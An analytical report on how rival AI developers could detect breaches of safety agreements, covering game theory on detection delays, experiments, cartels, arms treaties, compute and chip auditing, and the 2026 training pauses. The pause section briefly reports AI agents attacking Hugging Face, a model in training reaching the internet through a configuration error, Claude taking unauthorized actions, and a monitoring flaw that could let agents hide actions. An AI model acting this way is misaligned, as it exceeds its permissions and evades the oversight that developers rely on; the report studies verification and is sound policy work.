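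*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies players who learn about each other's actions after random delays and don't know whether the others have learned the same thing yet. The paper's solution is for everyone to wait to respond until the news has probably reached all of them. Each observation is dated, so the players know which period it is about.

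In the simplest case, the delay has an upper limit. Suppose news of any month's conduct reaches everyone within two months. The players can then treat the game as three separate games, or "threads". The first consists of January, April, July and October, the second starts in February, and the third starts in March. What a player did in January affects only how the others behave in April, July and so on. By then they have all seen the evidence, so each thread works like a game with no delay.

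However, each thread comes round only once every three months, so players need more patience. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and no delay, players cooperate if next month's payoff counts for at least 50% of this month's. With three threads, a payoff three months away must count for at least 50%, so next month's payoff must count for at least 79%. In a contest expected to last about a year, next month's payoff counts for 91%, which is enough for up to seven threads, or a delay of up to six months. This agrees with the earlier limit of 7.6 months for detection and response together.

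A company could hardly race every third month and comply in between, so the threads are best understood as a proof that waiting can work. In practice, developers might keep all their evidence to themselves until a common review date and then respond together.

If some news may arrive very late or never, waiting reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that communication can deal with the uncertainty that remains. After every period, all players report what they have observed, and if the reports disagree, the players return to the one-shot equilibrium, which in the AI case means racing. Because they wait before comparing reports, honest players seldom disagree just because news has not yet reached one of them. A player that lies risks losing future cooperation. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain outcomes better for everyone than racing, even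 though nobody can check their reports.

The result depends on reports travelling much faster than the evidence. It also holds only for very patient players, so it is less reassuring if the contest may end soon. The threat to race deters lying only by developers that prefer the agreement to a race. A developer that wanted a race anyway could start one with a false accusation and blame its rival.

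### When the parties disagree about the rule

When a promise is vague, like the Bletchley promise of access for testing, rivals can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether someone broke it. If two developers promise "adequate testing" before release, one may take this to mean four weeks of tests and the other six.

Waiting for a second alarm doesn't help here, because the same disagreement recurs every month. In the opening example, 5% of the companies that complied got a false alarm. Suppose four-fifths of those alarms came from checkers who read the rule more strictly than the companies did. The same 39 companies would then be flagged every month, along with a few others at random. After two alarms in a row, the chance of a breach would still be about 25%, compared with 84% if the errors were independent.

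Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes AI companies understand each other's actions perfectly, whereas an unclear agreement may have no "bright line between defection and non-defection" for rivals to respond to. They add that cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company might unintentionally fall short by investing too little in safety without foreseeing the consequences. There may also be little consensus about whether a particular AI system is safe, which makes a promise to keep systems "safe" harder to check than a promise to run a particular test.

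For unclear agreements, Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010) offers a model of partners who have to learn what cooperation involves. At first, one partner does not know when the other is able to help, so it sometimes has to punish an unavoidable failure. With experience it gets better at telling which failures were avoidable, and wasteful punishment becomes rarer. AI developers could learn in the same way from a series of small disputes about testing. But they may not have many model releases to learn from, and testing that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

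They would have less to learn if the threshold were clearer. For example, the developers could promise at least 200 hours of expert testing for each of three named dangers before release, and have an outside auditor log the hours. The auditor could then establish a breach without judging whether the tests were good enough, and all the rivals would draw the same conclusion from the log. They would detect a breach sooner because they would not have to argue about the rule first.

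A clear rule may be better than an unclear one even if it covers less. In the table of triggers above, the agreement is worth 2.47 a month with a 20% chance of a false alarm and 2.87 with a 5% chance. If a clearer rule reduced false alarms by that much and left the temptation to cheat unchanged, the developers could give up 0.4 a month of the agreement's benefits, a fifth of what they gain by cooperating instead of racing, and be no worse off.

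The threshold would not measure the quality of the tests or cover any danger that nobody had thought to name. A developer could comply in full by spending its 200 hours on easy tests. It might even move its best testers from an unlisted danger to a listed one, which would make the model less safe. Because AI models change quickly, a threshold that seemed demanding one year could be trivial the next.

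A fixed number also makes no allowance for bad luck. A developer that logged 195 hours because a tester fell ill would be in breach, and its rivals might be tempted to excuse it. Green and Porter's cartel model shows that if rivals always accept such an excuse, cheats can use it too. A small automatic penalty, such as a week's delay to the release, would preserve the incentive to comply without starting a race.

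Developers could use both kinds of promise but respond differently when one is broken. They would promptly penalize a company that missed a clear minimum, but would send a complaint that tests were "inadequate" in some broader sense to an outside panel before anyone retaliated. The minimum standards due under the White House accord could serve as the clear minimums if the companies agreed on common ones.

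## Evidence from experiments, cartels and arms treaties

According to the models, faster detection should help cooperation when the evidence is clear but may harm it when the evidence is noisy. Economists have tested both predictions in laboratories, mostly on students playing for small sums of money. Cartels and arms treaties provide evidence where the stakes are much larger, but nobody could vary the detection delay while holding everything else constant.

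### A prisoner's dilemma at different speeds

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) is the most direct test of speed. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then switched partners and started again, more than 30 times in all. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and a player who cooperated with a defector earned nothing.

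In the continuous version, 38 players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw their partner's switches almost at once. Another version divided the minute into eight steps of 7.5 seconds, and players saw their partner's choice only when a step ended. In a third, they saw it only at the end of the minute. Once the players had some experience, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in the continuous version, 25% with eight steps and zero when they saw nothing until the end.

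Friedman and Oprea used four sets of payoffs. The table adds the fraction (T − R)/(T − C), which determines the longest tolerable delay in the basic repeated-game formula.

| T | R | (T − R)/(T − C) | Median cooperation, continuous | Median cooperation, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2.5 | 93% | 75% |
| 18 | 4 | 1.75 | 89% | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 1.5 | 91% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 1.25 | 81% | 0% |

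When reactions were slow, a smaller fraction meant weaker cooperation, as the formula would suggest. The payoffs made little difference when reactions were fast. This is encouraging for AI agreements, because nobody knows the real payoffs, and quick detection and response may make knowing them less important.

In three further sessions, Friedman and Oprea kept the payoffs in the second row and varied the number of steps from two to 60. Cooperation never got going when steps lasted 15 or 30 seconds. It rose almost in a straight line as the steps got shorter, and came close to the continuous level with one-second steps. A delay of a quarter of the game was therefore too long, and a sixtieth was short enough. In an 18-month contest, these delays would be four and a half months and nine days. There is no particular reason to expect the proportions to carry over from a one-minute game, but they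 suggest that a delay can greatly reduce cooperation well before it makes cooperation impossible.

Longer steps delayed both the news of a defection and the chance to respond to it, so the results reflect the combined detection and response delay (D + ℓ) and can't show which of the two matters more.

The median pair in the continuous version was cooperating within five seconds and continued until the last few seconds, even though the players knew exactly when each game would end. By the backward reasoning described earlier, they should have defected from the start, however fast they could react. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by supposing that people ignore small losses. A player who cooperates until the partner defects loses at most (T + R − C)τ compared with perfect timing, where τ is the reaction time as a share of the game. With the payoffs in the second row, this maximum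 is about 0.12 points in the continuous version, where players took around 0.6 seconds to react, and 1.5 points with eight steps. Full cooperation was worth 10 points.

A fixed expiry date may therefore harm an agreement less than the theory implies, if rivals can detect and respond to a breach quickly. But full cooperation earned a student 50 cents per game, and 1% of that is easier to ignore than 1% of a company's future profits.

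Early breaches rarely ended cooperation permanently. When a player in the continuous version defected with more than ten seconds left, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, and the pair eventually resumed cooperating in 85%. Forgiveness was easy because the defector had gained almost nothing, whereas a developer would keep a model it had trained in secret.

### Late and doubtful evidence

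*Cooperative Institutions*, a working paper by Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), reports an experiment in which players never saw each other's choices, unlike Friedman and Oprea's players, who always did. Instead, they saw a signal that went up 75% of the time if both cooperated and 50% of the time otherwise. One group watched the signal live, and another received it in 15-second blocks, a substantial delay in games that lasted 105 seconds on average.

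Pairs earned significantly more with the live signal than with the blocks, even though in theory a pair could earn more than 29 of a possible 30 points per period with the blocks and no more than 20 with the live signal. The blocks do better in theory because players who see more evidence at once punish fewer innocent partners. The sealed reports described in the previous section do better in theory for the same reason.

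This result counts against relying on sealed quarterly reports. Evdokimov and Rahman note that the benefits of frequent feedback may outweigh the theoretical advantage of delay. But their players had only seconds to interpret a moving line. Companies with months to design a punishment rule, and statisticians to help them, might make better use of delayed evidence.

Communication also raised earnings, with or without the delay. Pairs that could tell each other their plans and watch the signal live earned more than the theoretical maximum for players who respond only to public information.

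An older study, *A laboratory study of voluntary public goods provision with imperfect monitoring* (Cason and Khan, 1999), found that faster information did not raise contributions to a shared benefit unless group members could also talk face to face. In one version of the experiment, which ran over 17 sessions, members learned of each other's contributions only every six periods. Talking raised contributions dramatically even with this delay.

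Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, tested Sannikov and Skrzypacz's prediction that an intermediate speed works best when evidence is noisy. Pairs of students at Tilburg University acted as companies that could each sell three or four units. They saw the market price but not each other's sales. One extra unit lowered the price by 1 on average, but random shocks moved it by at least that much 44% of the time, so a low price was weak evidence of cheating. Players could change their output every one, two or three periods, depending on the version. In theory, they could sustain collusion only in the two-period version.

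Players who could not communicate chose the cooperative output 28%, 24% and 23% of the time at the three speeds, and the differences were not significant. When players could chat before the game, they colluded much more often, and significantly more at the middle speed, as predicted. But Bigoni and colleagues found that speed mattered far less than communication. Developers that have never discussed what counts as a breach, or how they would respond to one, may gain little from faster monitoring.

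Whether rivals see the same evidence seems to matter less than theory suggests, at least for pairs. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 206 students at New York University play a prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of ending after each round. One group saw their partner's choices accurately. The other two groups saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Both partners could see these signals in one group, while the signals were private in the other. The experiment varied the quality of the evidence but not its timing.

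| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, visible to both | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signals, private | 61% | 46% |

People cooperated more with noisy shared signals than with accurate information, which is odd, and other experiments have found the opposite. The results with private signals are more interesting, because cooperation is so hard to sustain with them in theory. Even with shared signals, a strict trigger strategy would have ended cooperation at the first false alarm. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that it would have captured only 37% of the gain from full cooperation. Most players who cooperated under noisy monitoring were more lenient and did not punish after just one bad signal. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy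 reduced the damage from noise.

Larger groups have more trouble sustaining cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which players met a different member of their group every round and did not see what happened in other pairs. The players failed to sustain cooperation even in groups small enough for it to be possible in theory. The signatories of a safety agreement would face a similar problem if each knew only about its own dealings with the others.

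Leniency can also backfire in a group, and faster responses are of limited use if people are unsure whether to respond. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, put players in groups of 12 and let them drop partners and propose new ones. In some groups, a player's record did not always show what the player had meant to do. This uncertainty significantly reduced cooperation, while more frequent chances to change partners raised it only slightly, if at all. Players gave defectors the benefit of the doubt and stayed linked to them, so cooperators did not form groups of their own.

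*Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2021) found no sign that close monitoring offends honest partners. In its experiment with 176 participants, one partner could check the other's effort before choosing their own. Participants chose high effort 72% of the time when the partner who could be checked later learned whether a check had taken place, and 58% when checks stayed hidden. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

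All these players chose between clearly defined actions, so nobody could dispute whether a player had defected. With AI safety agreements, a developer might argue over whether its tests were adequate. The laboratory results are therefore more informative about how people use evidence of defection than about how hard it is to get.

### Cartels that checked each other's sales

Cartels have worked hard to get such evidence. Evdokimov and Rahman note that the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that controlled much of US railway freight in the late nineteenth century, published weekly statistics so that members could check on each other. It chose frequent, noisy figures over delayed ones, in line with Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment. Price wars still broke out several times in the 1880s, as Green and Porter's theory would predict.

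Later cartels had to hide from the authorities but still kept records for their members. Aoyagi and colleagues summarise research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members went to great lengths to make their sales known within the cartel. Members also transferred profits through sales to one another, so a company that had sold too much could compensate the others by buying from them.

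As with audits on known dates, the reporting interval limits how soon such a system can expose cheating. The lysine cartel switched to monthly reports after its price target failed, which shows that companies may accept more intrusive monitoring once they have seen a looser scheme break down. AI developers would find it harder to copy the cartel's reports than its monthly schedule. Lysine is easy to measure by the tonne, and customers and customs officials keep their own records of it, but few people outside an AI developer would have records showing that it had skipped a safety test.

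Good monitoring did not always save a cartel. The vitamin C cartel fell apart in 1995, while the cartels in vitamins A and E lasted until prosecutors broke them up in 1999. Chinese producers outside the vitamin C cartel had been taking a growing share of its market. Their growth lowered the payoff from mutual compliance (C) until the cartel was worth little to its members. Detecting cheats faster would not have brought those customers back. A safety agreement among a few American companies has the same weakness if developers that never signed it catch up.

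The cartels that economists can study are unrepresentative, because most either operated openly, before competition law forbade it, or were caught by authorities who seized their records. A cartel that relied on trust and kept no records would be much harder to find, and one that collapsed within weeks might leave no trace. Cartels with the worst cheating problems may also have monitored their members most closely. The records show that companies facing a strong temptation to cheat thought frequent reports were worth the trouble and the legal risk, but can't show how much longer the reports made a cartel last.

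### Two Soviet breaches

The Soviet Union broke two arms treaties, and the violations were discovered in very different ways. It broke one with a radar station the size of a large building, which American satellites could photograph. It also ran a banned biological weapons programme inside laboratories that had civilian uses.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention, in force from March 1975 |
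| Start of the breach | Around 1980 | March 1975, when an existing programme continued |
| First trace seen abroad | Mid-1983, by satellite | Reports of an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 |
| Attribution | US findings of January 1984 and February 1985 | A senior scientist's defection in October 1989 |
| Admission | October 1989 | 1992 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was deep inside Siberia and pointed across Soviet territory. Nobody doubted who had built it, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification.

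The dispute went on for years. The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987 and suspended construction the following month. It agreed to dismantle the station in September 1989. That October, more than six years after the satellites first spotted the station, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station violated the treaty.

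This slow process did little military harm, because the radar was never finished. When a large structure takes most of a decade to build, governments have time to respond even if they spend years arguing about its purpose. A developer that skipped its safety tests could deploy the model within weeks, so a similar argument over the purpose or adequacy of its work would take up all the time available to respond.

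The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme grew after the treaty took effect. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980. The outbreak was a strong clue, but outsiders could not rule out an innocent cause. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

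Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in the programme, provided the evidence that changed this when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership privately in 1990, and their experts visited several of the sites in January 1991. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Detection took about fourteen and a half years, counted from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. It would have taken about five years if the anthrax outbreak had been enough to act on.

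Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but most knew only their own part of the work, and they could not easily leave the country or speak to foreigners. So the secret lasted longer than Stigler's arithmetic would predict for one shared so widely. The number of people who know about a breach is a poor guide to how long detection will take unless they also understand what they are seeing and can safely tell someone outside.

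Unlike the two superpowers, AI companies have no spy satellites and no intelligence service to check a defector's story against other sources. However, their employees can resign, talk to journalists and join rivals at far less risk than Pasechnik ran. Companies would therefore have to rely more on insiders than the United States did at Krasnoyarsk, but could reasonably hope to hear from them much sooner than Western governments heard from anyone inside the Soviet programme.

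## Detecting shortcuts in training

A secret training run, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, needs equipment that is hard to hide. A developer might promise not to train new models for six months, or to respect a compute limit, which caps the computation used to train any one model. Breaking either promise on a large scale might require running 10,000 advanced chips for months. With cooling, they would draw around 15 megawatts of electricity.

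Other shortcuts leave no such trace because they don't change how many chips or how much power a training run uses. A developer might skip a risk assessment it promised to do halfway through a run, keep training after a failed one, or move its safety staff to other work. The evidence is in test results, emails and staff lists, which outsiders see only if an insider speaks up or the developer gives them access.

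Some breaches would leave both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of models during training and testing. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to generate the outputs it monitors. A developer that secretly switched it off would free chips for other work, so an auditor might notice a gap in the logs or a change in how the chips were used.

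### Satellites and electricity

Anyone can buy satellite images, and a large data centre takes many months to build, so outsiders can often spot one before it opens. They can roughly estimate its size from its cooling equipment and power lines. Electricity use shows whether it is running, but usually only the operator, the utility and the government have that data.

Neither source shows what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They think it would be difficult to identify training from power use if the operator were trying to deceive inspectors. It might become feasible if the operator let inspectors see its code for a while, because they could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work. But a developer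 could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be hard to find too. They would rather track the chips, which come from a few suppliers.

### Accounting for every chip

In chip accounting, a developer keeps a register of what its chips have done, and auditors check its accuracy. The developer then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

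*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might sustain 40% of that, so reaching the limit would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Auditors would have to account for just over 90% of them to rule out a forbidden run in that month. If the developer could spread the run over three months, auditors would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours in that period.

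Physical inspections are the simplest way to check the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart say inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and colleagues would also use challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a site they suspect. But a count doesn't show how the chips were used last month, and a developer with a few hours' warning could pause a training run until the inspectors left.

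Cloud providers have some of the missing information. They know how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for it, but they may not know what the customer used them for. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so Google may already hold evidence about a rival that it has no right to use. No outside company has such records for developers that run their own data centres.

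### Checking training logs and other records

A developer can save snapshots of a model at regular points during training. To check the training log, an auditor picks a stretch between two snapshots, repeats it with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the second snapshot. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 20 at random gives a 64% chance of including at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating 60 raises the chance to 95%.

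To check a training log, the auditor needs the developer's data and code. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Even a perfect log of one run is no evidence against a second run elsewhere, so log checks are useful only alongside a reliable count of the chips.

Detecting skipped assessments and cuts in safety staff requires a more ordinary kind of audit, in which someone reads the records and talks to employees. METR has done something similar at Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports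 that Anthropic agreed to outside evaluation in October. METR published its findings in November, less than two months later. But METR was measuring progress at a company that had invited it in, and finding something that managers wanted to hide could take far longer.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

A chip can help prove its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. An attacker who extracted the chip's private key could defeat the check by having another device answer in its place.

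The hardware guarantees that Aarne and Petrie study would also cover what a chip does. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie still described the technology as proposed. AI chips without it would have to go on a register.

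Somebody could also sabotage the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in a thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 63%. This would help against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but would do little to stop someone from smuggling out a finished model, which might take a single doctored device.

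Limits on connections between chips are simpler. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Each group could still send answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though inspectors would have to watch the equipment.

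The table compares the methods. Measured times come from real cases, while inferred times are rough guesses based on how often a method produces data and how long it would take to rule out innocent explanations.

| Method | What it shows | Who can see it | Time to a usable finding | Main source of error | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Sites, their size and electricity use | Anyone for images; utilities and governments for power | Several months (inferred) | Training looks like other work | For finding sites, but not for proving a breach |
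| Chip accounting | Chip-hours with no verified use | Auditors with access | 1–2 months with monthly checks (inferred) | Unregistered chips and mislabelled work | Only for counting chips |
| Cloud-provider records | Chips and hours each customer rented | The provider | 1–2 months with monthly bills (inferred) | Purpose unknown; company-owned sites missing | The records exist, but rivals can't see them |
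| Physical inspections | Chips and wiring on the day | Inspectors | Days to weeks after a visit begins (inferred) | Undeclared sites; runs stopped for the visit | Yes, with consent |
| Repeating logged training | Whether a declared run matches its log | Auditors in a trusted data centre | Weeks (inferred) | Undeclared runs | Not between rivals that distrust each other |
| Review of internal records | Tests, decisions and staffing | Outside evaluators | Under 2 months from agreement to publication (measured, METR at Anthropic) | Missing or misleading records | Yes, with consent |
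| Reporting or limiting hardware | Location or type of work | Whoever receives the reports | Minutes to days (inferred) | Tampering; older chips | No; under 2 years to develop one version (published estimate) |

### A four-month secret run

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model for 120 days on 10,000 H100s during an agreed pause. The run uses about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 40 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Auditors check the chip accounts either every 30 days or every 90. Each check has an 80% chance of exposing the run, and the auditors then need ten days to confirm the finding and tell the other developers. The rivals' response takes effect 44 days after that, as in the hypothetical case in the first section.

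The response therefore begins 54 days after a successful check. The check must take place by day 66 for the response to begin before the run ends.

| | Monthly checks | Quarterly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence, if the run starts just after a check | Day 40 | Day 100 |
| Share of the run complete by then | 33% | 83% |
| Earliest response | Day 84 | Day 144 |
| Chance of a response before the run ends | 96% | None |
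| The same chance if the run starts on a random day | 97% | 59% |

The quarterly checks would probably still expose the breach, and in a long contest the prospect of losing the agreement might deter the developer. But if the developer chooses when to start the run, the checks cannot prevent it from finishing the model. Surprise checks averaging one a quarter would give a 44% chance of a response in time, whichever day the run began.

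The 96% figure for monthly checks assumes that errors in different checks are independent. If auditors accept a false label for a training run once, such as "customer service", they will probably accept it again, and the chance of a timely response stays at about 80%. In that case, trying a different method would help more than checking more often.

### Smaller, scattered and more efficient runs

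The example assumes a training run large enough to stand out. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators towards distributed training, in which many smaller data centres work on one model. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. One hundred groups of 16 working together would need only 18 days if they lost no speed, or 36 days if slow connections halved their speed. The 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, a small sum for a leading developer, and each group on its own would be legal. To detect the breach, inspectors would have to find out that the groups were working together.

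Better algorithms are a slower but more general problem, because they let developers train a model of a given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit. If the computation required fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match that model without exceeding the limit about 15 months after DeepSeek trained it. The models permitted under a fixed limit therefore become more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well, but such research leaves much less for a chip inspector to find.

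More efficient training also leaves less time for detection. After one year of the same progress, the 120-day run would take 40 days on the same chips. Even if auditors spotted it on the first day, it would finish before the 54 days needed for confirmation and response had passed. The parties could lower the compute limit each year to keep pace, but inspections would then cover more and more ordinary work.

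Compute limits also work best for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers now do much of their training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds. The chips spend much of that time running the model, which looks a lot like serving customers. Limits on connections would be less effective here too, because separate groups of chips could run the attempts and send back only the results.

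### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced pauses in 2026. Both acted on their own, so they did not have to prove anything to their rivals, but the announcements show how much outsiders could have learned about a pause under an agreement.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its first pause, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The pause was already over, so nobody outside the company could have checked it while it lasted. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

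*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) revealed the pause on 1 September. According to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*, which summarises the company's later share prospectus, Anthropic had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A rival with perfect data on Anthropic's power use could not have told which environments were suspended and which stayed in use.

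OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it announced the pause in late September, while it was still under way. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought that OpenAI was still paused. If the rival had paused its own training in response, it would have stayed paused while OpenAI continued training.

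Watching OpenAI's data centres would probably not have closed that gap, because the chips may have been as busy during the pause as before it. The company used the pause to test its defences by having AI agents try to break out, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the computing power involved as vast.

Outside evaluators had some access by then, but not enough to settle the matter. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

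Anthropic next delayed pretraining. It said in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently put off a new base model for more than a month, and on 30 November Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

| Pause | When outsiders learned of it | What a rival could have confirmed |
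|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | 18 August, after it ended | That OpenAI said so |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training in summer | 1 September | That Anthropic said so |
| OpenAI, about 20 September to 1 October | Late September for the start, 23 October for the end | That OpenAI said so, with the end reported 22 days late |
| Anthropic, pretraining delayed from November to January | 26 October | A claim in a prospectus, where a false statement is a legal risk |

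The prospectus is the best evidence in the table. The Tech Trenches commentator scorns the delay but accepts, because of the prospectus, that Anthropic probably did move something. But liability to investors does not let a rival check the dates.

A delay is also hard to verify, because it depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Anthropic could have made the delay easier to verify by giving an outside evaluator a sealed copy of its training schedule beforehand. A promise to cap the number of chips used for pretraining between two dates would be easier still, since an evaluator could compare it with the chip records every week. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. They might be able to do such checks, if they are free to tell rivals the result.

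### What inspections give away

Developers have good reasons to limit who sees their records. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue, in Gan's summary, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who count missiles also learn where the missiles are. An AI inspector who repeats part of a training run sees the methods that make the model good, and one who checks a data centre's defences learns how a thief might get in.

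Even limited exposure of secrets may ruin an agreement. In Gan's worked case, cooperation leaves each country only 0.64 better off than racing at the start of the pause, and 0.30 a year later. If losing secrets harms either country by more than that margin, it will prefer to race. Evenly matched developers might mind less, since each would learn something from the other, but neither would gain if the secrets reached a company outside the agreement.

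A verifier can check a claim without seeing the information behind it. Some Nvidia chips already have a sealed area in which code approved by both sides can examine a model without either side seeing the other's data. The code could report only that the model was the declared one and had passed its tests. A secure processor could also confirm that a chip's memory matched the declared work without showing anyone the memory's contents.

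Both sides would have to trust the equipment. For parties that cannot agree on a supplier, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%.

For now, the objection is stronger than the reply. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they review need years of development, and existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Rival companies are weaker attackers, so the technology might be good enough for them sooner. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse that access.

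Developers can compromise by letting an embedded evaluator see everything and tell rivals only whether the company has kept its promise. Protecting the company's secrets then depends on the evaluator's discretion and computer security. This may be the best option for detecting a skipped risk assessment or a depleted safety team, even when the hardware is ready, because someone has to read the records and ask the staff what happened.

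## Detecting shortcuts in deployment

When a developer releases a model to the public, rivals can start testing it the same day and may find a missing safeguard within hours or days. But developers also use their models internally, often before release, and outsiders may have no way to see a shortcut taken there.

The wording of a promise determines whether it covers internal use. A developer that promises to finish its tests "before release" can use an untested model internally for months without breaking its promise. If it promises to finish them before anyone uses the model for real work, the same internal use breaks the promise on the first day, but its rivals may not find out until long after the release.

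### What a released model reveals

Outsiders can check for any safeguard that users encounter. If a developer promises that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, testers can ask for that help and see whether the model refuses. They can't see whether the company monitors how people use the model, or which tests it ran before release.

A deployed model's behaviour is weak evidence of whether its developer ran the safety tests, because an untested model may be safe by luck and a well-tested one may still have flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer skipped its tests. Outsiders have an 8% chance of finding a serious flaw in the first week if it skipped them, and a 4% chance if it ran them. Most skipped tests would then go unnoticed, and finding a flaw would raise the chance that the developer had skipped its tests only from 10% to 18%.

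Skilled testers find flaws in products that a company has already checked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI had also tested the product internally, so the flaws were not evidence that it had broken a promise.

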